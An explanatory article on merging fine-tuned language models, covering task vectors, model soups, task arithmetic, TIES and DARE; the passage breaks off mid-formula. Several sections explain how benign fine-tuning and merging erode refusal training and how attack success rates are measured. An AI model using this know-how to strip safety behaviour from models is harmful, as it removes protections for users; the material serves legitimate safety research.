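# Merging separately fine-tuned language models: interference between skills and loss of safety behaviour

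## Fine-tuned models, task vectors and refusal training

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The networks are typically copies of one language model, each trained further for a different task, such as answering medical questions or writing code. Adding or averaging the copies' weights produces a single model of the original size, usually without further training, that can ideally do all the tasks. In practice, the skills can interfere with each other, and the merged model may answer harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

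Many people who merge models download them from public hubs such as Hugging Face. They need only the weights, so they can merge a medical model with a coding model even if the medical model was trained on confidential patient records. Merging also takes little computing power. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, notes that consumer hardware is enough, sometimes without a graphics processor, and estimates that at the time of writing roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard came directly from merging. Leaderboards attract enthusiasts, so that share probably overstates how common merged models are in products. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, credit toolkits such as MergeKit with making merging accessible to people without deep knowledge of the algorithms.

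### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

For the purposes of merging, an eight-billion-parameter language model is a list of eight billion numbers, written θ. Pretraining gives these numbers their first useful values by training the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions and seldom refuses anything. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained values on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose.

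Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse some requests. Developers train the model on example conversations that include refusals, or they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind (reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version). The result is an aligned chat model. Refusal depends on the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, so further training for an unrelated purpose can disrupt it.

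Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes less. The trainer freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 16, the two thin matrices hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. The product BA is a weight change like any other, so adapters can be merged. Whoever merges two adapters has to compute each product BA before adding them, because adding the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplying produces cross terms that were in neither adapter.

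### Task vectors and the merge formula

The models that go into a merge are its parents, and the common model from which they started is the base. Subtracting the base from a parent, weight by weight, leaves what fine-tuning changed. This difference is the parent's task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Nearly every merge in the later cases is a version of one formula:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i f(τ_i)

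Each λ_i is a merge coefficient, a number that scales parent i's changes. The function f is the processing a method applies to the task vectors before adding them. In plain task arithmetic, f leaves the task vectors unchanged. TIES and DARE, two widely used methods, discard part of each vector first. In TIES, how one vector is processed also depends on the others.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with base values (1.0, 2.0). A maths parent has ended up at (1.4, 2.1) and a coding parent at (1.3, 1.7). Their task vectors are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.3). With both coefficients at 0.5 and no processing, the merged model is

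(1.0, 2.0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.3, −0.3) = (1.35, 1.9),

which is simply the average of the two parents. The first weight is fine, since both parents wanted it higher and it is higher. The second is a sign conflict: maths training raised it a little, coding training lowered it more, and the merged value lies below the base, on the wrong side for maths. Raising both coefficients to 1 gives (1.7, 1.8). Now the first weight has overshot both parents and the second is further still from where maths training left it. Whether any of this matters depends on how sensitive each skill is to each weight, which the arithmetic can't tell anyone. When a parent's skill does suffer because of the other parents' changes, the name for it is interference.

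The choice of base model also matters a good deal. If the base is an aligned chat model, refusal is already in θ_base, and the task vectors contain only later changes, including any damage to refusal. If the base is the raw pretrained model, refusal is in the task vectors of the parents that had safety training, and the coefficients scale it down along with everything else. Averaging one such parent with one that never had safety training puts half of the safety-related change into the merged model.

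### Why the parents need a common ancestor

One could apply the formula to any two models of the same shape, but for most pairs the result would be useless, partly because the models order their neurons differently. Swapping two neurons in a layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings, and networks that start from different random weights generally end up with unrelated ones. Averaging these networks position by position therefore mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid this problem because they inherit its ordering.

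Researchers test compatibility by measuring the loss (the network's prediction error, so lower is better) at points along the straight line between two models:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1

The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues formalised this notion in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). The midpoint of the line is the plain average of the two models, so a negligible barrier means that the averaged model's loss is at most slightly higher than the average of their losses.

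The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned one pretrained network twice on the same new task and found no barrier between the two results. Networks trained on that task from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. So the shared starting point has to include some training. The fine-tuned networks were also much closer together. On a clipart dataset, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch.

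Distance matters because of a standard inequality that Song and Zheng give for the average of two models:

Loss(θ_average) − ½(Loss(θ_1) + Loss(θ_2)) ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²

Here K limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change from place to place. The maximum possible damage grows with the square of the distance, so with the clipart figures and the same K, it is about 21 times larger for the pair trained from scratch. The actual damage may be far lower. On chest X-rays the two distances were close, at 200 and 255, so I'd be wary of treating distance as the whole explanation.

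The loss barrier between independently trained language models can be very large. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between independently trained models from Pythia, a family of open research models. At one billion parameters the barrier was 4.60. In the usual logarithmic units, that means the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens it is choosing among) rises about a hundredfold. They then trained transformations that rearrange each network's internals without changing what it computes, and the barrier fell to 0.23. But this requires optimisation on text data, and a seven-billion-parameter pair from another family, OLMo, still had a significantly higher barrier than Pythia did at a similar size. Commonly used merging methods don't attempt this alignment. According to *Can Heterogeneous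 Language Models Be Fused?* (2026), they overwhelmingly assume that the models share an initialisation and architecture, and often a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens).

A common ancestor is still no guarantee. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, which differed only in the random seed. The seed set the order of the training data and the starting values of a small new output layer. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each and large ones between them. Copies in one cluster relied on shared words, whatever their order, and copies in the other were sensitive to syntax. They had similar scores on the ordinary test and had learned different ways of passing it. (The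 new output layer means that these copies didn't share quite everything at the start, which is a reason not to carry the result straight over to chat models.)

Neyshabur's and Juneja's pairs of models also differ from the merges people care about, because both models in each pair had learned the same task. The barrier was measured in that task's loss, so a flat path doesn't show that a maths skill and a coding skill will both survive at the midpoint. It also gives no evidence about refusal, which needs a separate test.

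### How researchers measure refusal

The usual test is a fixed list of harmful requests. Researchers put each request to the model, collect the answers, and have a judge, generally another language model, decide whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share that the judge marks as harmful:

ASR(θ) = (number of requests with a harmful answer) / (number of requests)

A model that gives 7 harmful answers to 100 requests has an attack success rate of 7%, and lower is safer.

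A model's measured harmfulness depends heavily on the list of requests and the judge. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 30 requests for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, 330 in all. Later papers use a version of this set called HEx-PHI. Their judge, GPT-4, scored every answer from 1 to 5, and their harmfulness rate counted only the 5s. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, instead used WildGuard, a small open classifier that is cheap and reproducible. They acknowledge that it can misjudge subtle cases and can't tell a proper refusal from an evasive answer. Percentages from different papers therefore aren't directly comparable, and comparisons between models within one experiment are more reliable.

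Fixed lists of requests are static tests. In an adaptive test, an attacker rewrites the requests until something works, so a model that does well on a static test may do badly on an adaptive one. Farn and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks because they wanted to know how ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's responses to plain requests. The attack success rate also means little without some evidence that the model can still answer normal questions, because a model so damaged by merging that it produces only harmless gibberish will score close to zero.

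### Fine-tuning alone can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning an aligned chat model on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken its refusal behaviour, which complicates safety results in merging. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, before most of those results appeared. They fine-tuned two such models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on several kinds of data. Deliberately harmful examples weakened refusal the most, but Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened it. The paper suggests that the model may forget part of its safety training as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

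Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. Farn and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmless tasks (reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use), with three random seeds each. The attack success rate went up in every combination of model and task. Model size didn't predict the damage, which was worse in the smaller Qwen models but in the larger Gemma model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety degradation in Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems. The most dramatic figure is from models that take spoken input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on harmless recordings raised the attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%, but the researchers had filtered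 those recordings, so this is a bad case rather than a typical one.

Studies trace the fragility of refusal to its dependence on a small share of a model's weights and on the first few tokens of an answer, since an answer that opens as a refusal tends to stay one. If they are right, a change that barely affects the average benchmark score could still eliminate many refusals. There are also signs that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them. The audio study found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the model's internal detection of such requests intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism near the model's output, which would also explain why safety is often recoverable.

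In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Scores hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. Refusal tolerated about as much noise as basic language ability did in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, but much less in a Mistral model. Fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random, though, and when the researchers moved a Qwen model in the direction that training on Alpaca had taken it, the range over which scores held steady was narrower. This second test is closer to merging, because a merge adds up task vectors, and each task vector is a direction in which fine-tuning moved a model.

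A merged model may refuse less than its base because one of its parents had already lost refusals before the merge. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an aligned base has an attack success rate of 2%, a coding model fine-tuned from it has 20%, and the merge of that coding model with a maths model also has 20%. The merged model then inherited the loss from its coding parent. If both parents had scored 2%, the merge itself would have caused the rise to 20%. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the base, every parent and the merged model with the same requests and the same judge, and many published comparisons leave out at least one of these models.

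## Model soups and task arithmetic: combining models by adding weights

Two papers from 2022 established weight merging as a practical technique. One introduced model soups, which average the weights of several models fine-tuned on the same task. The other introduced task arithmetic, which adds up the weight changes from fine-tuning on different tasks and so, unlike a soup, has to reconcile different goals.

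### Model soups: many runs on one task

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, then keep the run with the best score on held-out data and throw the others away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the runs instead. Their uniform soup is the plain average of all of them, so a few bad runs can spoil it. The greedy soup is more selective:

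1. Sort the runs by accuracy on held-out data and start with the best one.
2. Add the next run to the average.
3. Keep that run if held-out accuracy doesn't fall, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

By construction, the greedy soup scores at least as well as the best single run on the held-out data, though not necessarily on new data.

The main experiment used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. The researchers fine-tuned 72 copies of it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and also tested the resulting models on five variants of ImageNet with unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches. The ensemble in the table runs all 72 models and averages their outputs, so it takes 72 times as much compute as a single model.

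| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on the five variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 runs. With a much larger image model, it kept 14 of 58 and reached 90.94% accuracy, against 90.72% for the run the usual procedure would have picked. Gains on text were smaller. BERT improved by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two classification tasks and not at all on two others. The paper describes its language experiments as preliminary.

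An averaged model can outperform every run that went into it because the runs tend to end up on different sides of the same low-loss region, with better weights somewhere between them. Some runs with very high learning rates were an exception, with a loss barrier between them and the other runs, but they were also less accurate, so the greedy procedure left them out. Leaving out a run does a soup little harm because the remaining runs were trained for the same task, whereas leaving the coding model out of a merge of maths and coding models removes the coding skill.

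### Task arithmetic: addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors and three things to do with them:

- Addition: θ_base + λ(τ_1 + τ_2) should perform both tasks.
- Negation: θ_base − λτ should be worse at the task and otherwise much the same.
- Analogy: τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should help with a fourth task D, if A is to B as C is to D.

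With two parents and λ = 0.5, addition is the same calculation as a uniform soup. With eight parents, a plain average would keep only an eighth of each parent's change. That is fine for a soup, where the changes largely serve the same purpose, but it could easily be too little for eight separate skills, so task arithmetic leaves λ adjustable.

To test addition, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. They divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the specialist's, so 100% means no loss. Models merged from two tasks averaged 98.9%. With all eight task vectors available, the best merged model reached 91.2%, while joint training on all eight datasets gave 99.4%. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) added eight task vectors in three sizes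 of CLIP and found that larger models lost less, keeping 76.5%, 80.0% and 88.8% of the specialists' accuracy from smallest to largest.

The 2022 paper has less evidence for language models than for image models, but its language test was more realistic in one way, because it used models that other people had fine-tuned. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, an early text-to-text model, fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance on average, with more variation between pairs than for images.

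To make GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, less toxic by negation, the researchers first made it more toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity ratings, which raised the share of toxic texts it produced from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Three comparisons make this more convincing:

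- Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity slightly more, to 17.2.
- A random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the direction of the change matters.
- Training the model to predict toxic text badly eliminated toxic output, but perplexity exceeded ten billion. The model no longer produced usable language.

The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%. The experiment shows that subtraction can weaken an unwanted tendency, but it provides no evidence about how merging affects refusal, because GPT-2 had no safety training and producing fewer toxic continuations is different from refusing a harmful request.

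The analogies dealt with missing labels. Suppose a developer has Yelp reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled Amazon reviews. The estimated task vector for judging Amazon reviews is

τ_(Amazon, sentiment) ≈ τ_(Yelp, sentiment) + (τ_(Amazon, text) − τ_(Yelp, text)),

where the two text vectors come from training on the unlabelled reviews. In the mid-sized T5 model this raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% that training on labelled Amazon reviews achieved. That was the largest gain of six. The smallest was 0.1 points.

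### When addition should work

The simplest argument for adding task vectors assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x and θ_0 for the base weights. A first-order expansion then gives

f(x; θ_0 + Στ_i) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + Σ ∇f(x; θ_0)·τ_i

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. Each task vector contributes its own term to the expansion, and no term involves two tasks. The omitted higher-order terms include products of different task vectors, which allow coding training to alter the effect of maths training.

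But additive contributions can still interfere. On a maths question, the sum contains both the useful term ∇f(x_maths)·τ_maths and the coding term ∇f(x_maths)·τ_coding. Unless the coding term is close to zero, it will shift the answer, even though the question is unrelated to code.

The approximation isn't very accurate for real models either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with its first-order approximation and inserted the ordinary task vectors. For the smallest model, the accuracy of the eight-task merge dropped from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the successful merges must have depended on the non-linear part as well. However, the linear merge kept more of the accuracy of its own, weaker specialists (81.9% against 76.5%), which means its skills interfered less. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start combined better skills with reduced interference, giving a merged accuracy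 of 76.5%. That requires control over how the parents are trained, which people who merge downloaded models don't have.

The paper's own explanation is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on that task's inputs. If D_t is the set of inputs for task t, and no two of these sets overlap, the condition is

f(x; θ_0 + Σλ_iτ_i) = f(x; θ_0 + λ_tτ_t) for x in D_t,

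f(x; θ_0 + Σλ_iτ_i) = f(x; θ_0) for x outside every D_t.

Under this condition, the merged model answers a maths question exactly as it would if only the maths vector had been added. The effect of τ_t need not be linear, and the answer need not be good. To measure departures from the condition, the researchers counted how often the merged model and the single-task model gave different predictions on the same input.

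Disentanglement appears to come from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of the smallest size on each task, the specialists averaged 48.5%, but adding their task vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. This fits earlier evidence that a shared random initialisation isn't enough for merging.

The second line of the condition implies that if the base is an aligned chat model and harmful requests lie outside every task's inputs, a disentangled merge refuses them exactly as the base does. But fine-tuned chat models can violate the condition even before they are merged. In the loss of refusal that Qi and colleagues measured, a single task vector changed behaviour on inputs that had little to do with its task. Many harmful requests are also hard to place outside the task sets, because they can belong to an ordinary task, as a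 request for malware belongs to coding.

### Why orthogonal task vectors help, and why they aren't enough

Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image tasks were typically close to orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and suggested that this is why they can be added with little interference. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. To see why right angles would help, compare how far the merged model moves along τ_1 with how far τ_1 alone would have moved it:

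(τ_1 + τ_2)·τ_1 / ‖τ_1‖² = 1 + τ_1·τ_2 / ‖τ_1‖²

For orthogonal vectors the result is 1, so adding the second task's vector neither weakens nor strengthens the first task's change. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, only half of that change remains. The same problem occurs in a single weight when the two tasks change it in opposite directions, which is called a sign conflict.

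Another argument treats task vectors as approximate gradients, an interpretation that Crisostomi develops. Suppose that fine-tuning consisted of one gradient step of size η on the task's loss L_1. Then τ_1 = −η∇L_1, and the first-order effect of τ_2 on the first task's loss is

∇L_1·τ_2 = −(τ_1·τ_2)/η,

which is zero when the vectors are orthogonal. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way, so this is no longer a guarantee.

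Task vectors can interfere even when they are orthogonal. Suppose a model has two weights and its output on maths questions is f(x_maths) = w_1 + w_2. Maths training with the second weight frozen gives τ_maths = (1, 0), and coding training gives τ_coding = (0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal, yet adding the coding vector shifts the maths output by as much as adding the maths vector does. For the coding vector to leave the maths output unchanged, ∇f(x_maths)·τ_coding must be zero, and the angle between the task vectors doesn't determine whether it is.

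Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. With d weights, their cosine is typically around 1/√d in magnitude, which is about 0.00001 for eight billion weights. A small cosine between a maths vector and a coding vector is therefore roughly what one would expect from any two unrelated changes. It is weak evidence that their effects are separate, whereas a large cosine is more informative.

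*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors both follow when a model's features specialise by task. On this account, orthogonality is partly a symptom of specialisation, but it can still be a useful target because specialisation is hard to impose directly. The paper's method, OrthoReg, therefore promotes orthogonality, and it consistently improved several versions of task arithmetic in the reported experiments.

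### Choosing λ

A larger merge coefficient λ strengthens each skill but also increases interference. In the expansion, the useful first-order terms grow in proportion to λ, while the leading terms that mix two tasks grow with λ², so halving λ halves the useful terms and cuts the mixed ones to a quarter. The number of task pairs also grows, from one with two tasks to 28 with eight, which may partly explain why eight-task merges lose more. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the same pattern in CLIP. Disentanglement held well near the base model and deteriorated once the coefficients went above 1, and the best value was typically below 1.

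λ has to be found by experiment. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on held-out data. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to optimal, though the best value varied a lot between merges. For negation, they used the largest λ that kept the harm to other tasks within a limit, which for GPT-2 was a rise of half a point in perplexity.

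"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" uses one scaling coefficient, λ, for all tasks because searching for a separate one per task takes far more compute. A shared λ has 21 candidate values, while eight separate coefficients have 21⁸ combinations, about 38 billion. Either search needs some data from every task, so "merging without data" usually means without training data. If λ is chosen using maths and coding scores, the search doesn't measure refusal unless someone adds harmful requests to the held-out set.

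Tuning λ may also be a poor use of that data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Broader Look at Model Merging* that any choice of coefficients keeps the merged model within the span of the task vectors. With nine tasks, the search covers nine directions in a space of millions or billions of dimensions. This restriction is a form of implicit regularisation, which might prevent overfitting or exclude better models. The researchers compared the best coefficients they could find with ordinary gradient descent on all the weights (or on LoRA adapters, for language models), starting from the merged model and using the same held-out data. Gradient descent did better for all four merging methods they tested, on CLIP and on Qwen3 and Llama models of up to four billion parameters. In the vision tests, it did better even with one example per class.

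They then split the gradient-descent update for a nine-task CLIP merge into a part inside the span of the task vectors and a part outside it. The part inside the span lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, while the full update raised it by 17.66 points. So the interference in that merge was largely repairable, but not by any choice of coefficients. In the vision tests, gradient descent from the pretrained model beat task arithmetic with tuned coefficients, although starting from the merged model was better still.

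This weakens the case for tuning coefficients when labelled examples are available, and makes merging look more like a good starting point for a short round of training. But the experiments didn't test whether refusal survives that training.

### The same formula applied to probabilities

A second line of work from 2026 leaves the weights alone and adds outputs. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine the probabilities that a base model p_b and several specialists p_i assign to the next token:

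log p_merged = log p_b + Σ(log p_i − log p_b) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Apart from Z, this is task arithmetic with λ = 1 and log-probabilities in place of weights. The paper proves that the composition is correct if, at every token, at most one specialist departs from the base. The other specialists' terms then cancel, and the merged model follows the one that has something to add. It shows that adding weights is equivalent to adding outputs only for linear models whose specialists change different output coordinates, so for real language models the connection is an analogy.

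The condition applies to individual tokens, whereas weight disentanglement applies to whole inputs. One answer can contain both algebra and code if the two specialists don't both change the same token. A composition of maths and coding versions of Gemma 2 2B scored 30.5% on the coding test HumanEval+, above the coding specialist's 24.4%. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, it scored 41.2%, below the maths specialist's 50.2% but far above the base model's 3.2%. The weights were unchanged, so the lost maths points came from conflicts between the specialists' outputs. Some of the interference in weight merging may have the same cause. The evidence comes from one base model and lacks strong comparisons with merging methods. Composing more than two specialists sharply degraded the text.

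The formula also shows how a merged model could refuse less often than any of its parents. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an aligned base model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1. Two specialists fine-tuned from it each do so 90% of the time, or 9 to 1, so each fine-tuning has divided the odds by 11. Adding both changes in full divides the base model's odds by 121, to about 0.8 to 1, and the merged model refuses only 45% of the time. With both coefficients at 0.5, it refuses 90% of the time, like its parents. Weight merging would behave this way only as far as the first-order approximation holds. But two task vectors that each weaken refusal slightly can add up to a large loss, and in this example the cause would be that both shift refusal in the same direction, not that they conflict.

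## TIES and DARE: removing conflicting weight changes before merging

Task arithmetic adds every entry of every task vector, including changes that contribute nothing to a skill and changes that oppose each other. TIES and DARE, two methods from 2023, edit the task vectors before adding them. TIES removes small and conflicting changes, and DARE removes changes at random.

### Redundant changes and sign conflicts

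Yadav, Tam and colleagues introduced TIES in *TIES-MERGING* (2023). They attribute the damage in merged models to two causes, the first of which is redundant changes. Fine-tuning makes many small weight changes that the skill doesn't depend on. When the researchers kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each of eleven specialists' task vectors and reset the other weights to their base values, average performance stayed about the same.

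Such small changes do no harm in their own model, but they can dilute another model's important ones when the models are merged. Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.8 in one of eight models because the task needed it, while the same weight drifted up by 0.01 in the other seven. The average change is 0.11, so the merged model loses most of the change that the first model's task needed.

The second cause is sign conflicts. Even after trimming each vector to its largest 20%, Yadav and colleagues found conflicts between just two models, and the share of weights with a conflict rose steadily as they went up to eleven. Chance alone would produce a rise like this. If each of n models kept a random 20% of its entries, with random signs, the share of weights with at least one conflict would be

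1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ,

which is 2% for two models and 46% for eleven.

Without trimming, two unrelated task vectors should disagree in sign on about half of their weights, and real ones come close to that. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports conflict rates of 0.43 to 0.44 for pairs of tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports agreement at chance level between two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model trained as software agents. A high conflict rate is therefore roughly what to expect from any two models fine-tuned for different purposes, and it doesn't show that their skills are incompatible. The idea that conflicts cause the damage has still been influential, and in 2026 Song and Zheng described sign conflicts as perhaps the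 most harmful form of interference between weights.

### TIES step by step

TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". The task vector of model t is τ_t, and its entry at weight p is τ_t^p.

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. Call the result τ̂_t.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total: γ^p = sign(Σ_t τ̂_t^p).
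3. **Average the entries that agree.** Let A^p be the set of models whose trimmed entry at p has the elected sign. The merged change is τ_merged^p = (1/|A^p|) × Σ_(t in A^p) τ̂_t^p.

The merged model is then θ_base + λτ_merged, where λ is the merge coefficient, as before. When no held-out data is available for tuning, the paper recommends k = 20 and λ = 1.

In an example with two models of four weights each, trimming removes the fourth entry of each vector because it is the smallest.

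| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_A | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| τ_B | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Sum after trimming | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |

Both models change the third weight in the same direction, so TIES and plain averaging give the same value. On the first weight, averaging cuts model A's change from 0.9 to 0.3. TIES keeps it at 0.9 by discarding model B's change of −0.3, but this leaves the merged weight 1.2 away from B's value, compared with 0.6 under averaging. On the second weight, TIES keeps B's change and discards A's, so the merged weight is further from A's value than it would be under averaging.

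The third step also treats shared changes differently from task arithmetic. If eight models all raise a weight by 0.8, their sum is 6.4, so task arithmetic needs a small λ to avoid overshooting, and that same λ shrinks every change that only one model made. TIES gives a change of 0.8 whether all eight models or only one raised the weight by that amount.

The vote is weighted by size, so TIES works well only if the larger change is also the more important one. Suppose the base is a raw pretrained model, model B has had safety training, and its −0.3 change to the first weight helps it refuse harmful requests. TIES discards this change because maths or coding training moved the same weight further in the opposite direction. Trimming could also discard safety changes that are small everywhere. If the base is an aligned chat model, trimming can instead help preserve safety, because resetting a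 small change restores the aligned model's value. Yadav and colleagues measured only task performance, so their experiments don't show how often either effect occurs.

### What TIES gained in 2023

The researchers compared TIES with task arithmetic and several other methods on language and image models. The scores below are averages over each model's tasks, after they tuned the settings of both TIES and task arithmetic on held-out data. For the first row, they trained only a small set of vectors that rescale the model's internal activations, a technique called (IA)³. For the other rows, they fine-tuned all the model's weights, except in CLIP, where they fine-tuned only the image half.

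| Model and number of tasks | Separate specialists | Joint training | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B with (IA)³, 11 tasks | 71.4 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-Base, 7 tasks | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large, 7 tasks | 88.8 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Smaller CLIP, 8 tasks | 90.5 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Larger CLIP, 8 tasks | 94.2 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points but scored 6.7 to 15.3 points below joint training. With two tasks, both methods performed almost as well as the separately fine-tuned models, and TIES's advantage over task arithmetic grew with the number of tasks. Without held-out data for tuning, TIES scored higher than task arithmetic on three of the four fully fine-tuned models but lower on T5-Base (69.7 versus 73.2).

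Much of the benefit of TIES came from getting the size of the merged change right, so these results don't show that resolving sign conflicts was what helped. When the researchers removed one component at a time, skipping the sign election lowered performance by 1.4 points on T5-Base and 1.1 on the (IA)³ models. Counting the zeros in the average, which brings back dilution, lowered it by 1.9 and 3.2 points. Fixing λ at 1 instead of tuning it caused the largest drops, 2.5 and 5.2 points.

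Two further experiments on the (IA)³ models tested the effect of signs directly. In one, the researchers flipped the signs of a single model's largest weight changes, and performance fell further as they flipped more. Flipping the smallest 70% or 80% made little difference. These results support trimming the small changes and show that a model needs the correct signs on its large ones. The experiment didn't combine models, so it isn't evidence about conflicts between them.

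The other experiment is the best evidence for the sign-conflict account. The researchers trained one model jointly on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its weight changes in place of the vote, but still took the sizes of the changes from the separate specialists. The merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, above the score of the separate specialists. So for these models, having the right signs was nearly enough to match joint training, which scored 73.1. But those signs came from the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid, and they contain information about how to do all eleven tasks at once. The experiment shows that better signs exist and that the vote by size in ordinary TIES often fails to select them.

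### DARE: dropping changes at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", doesn't look at the size or sign of a change at all. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p:

τ̂^i = 0 with probability p, and τ̂^i = τ^i/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

Rescaling keeps the expected change the same:

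E[τ̂^i] = p × 0 + (1 − p) × τ^i/(1 − p) = τ^i

With p = 0.5, DARE might turn τ_A from the example into (1.8, 0, 0.8, 0). Other draws would keep different entries, but the average over all possible draws is τ_A. A neuron's input is a weighted sum, so its expected value doesn't change either.

An unchanged expectation wouldn't be much use if individual draws varied wildly, and a single weight does vary wildly. The variance of τ̂^i is (τ^i)² × p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the standard deviation is three times the size of the original change. DARE can work anyway because each neuron adds up thousands of such terms and the errors largely cancel. In the simplest case, where all n contributions to the sum are equal, the relative error is

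√(p / ((1 − p)n)),

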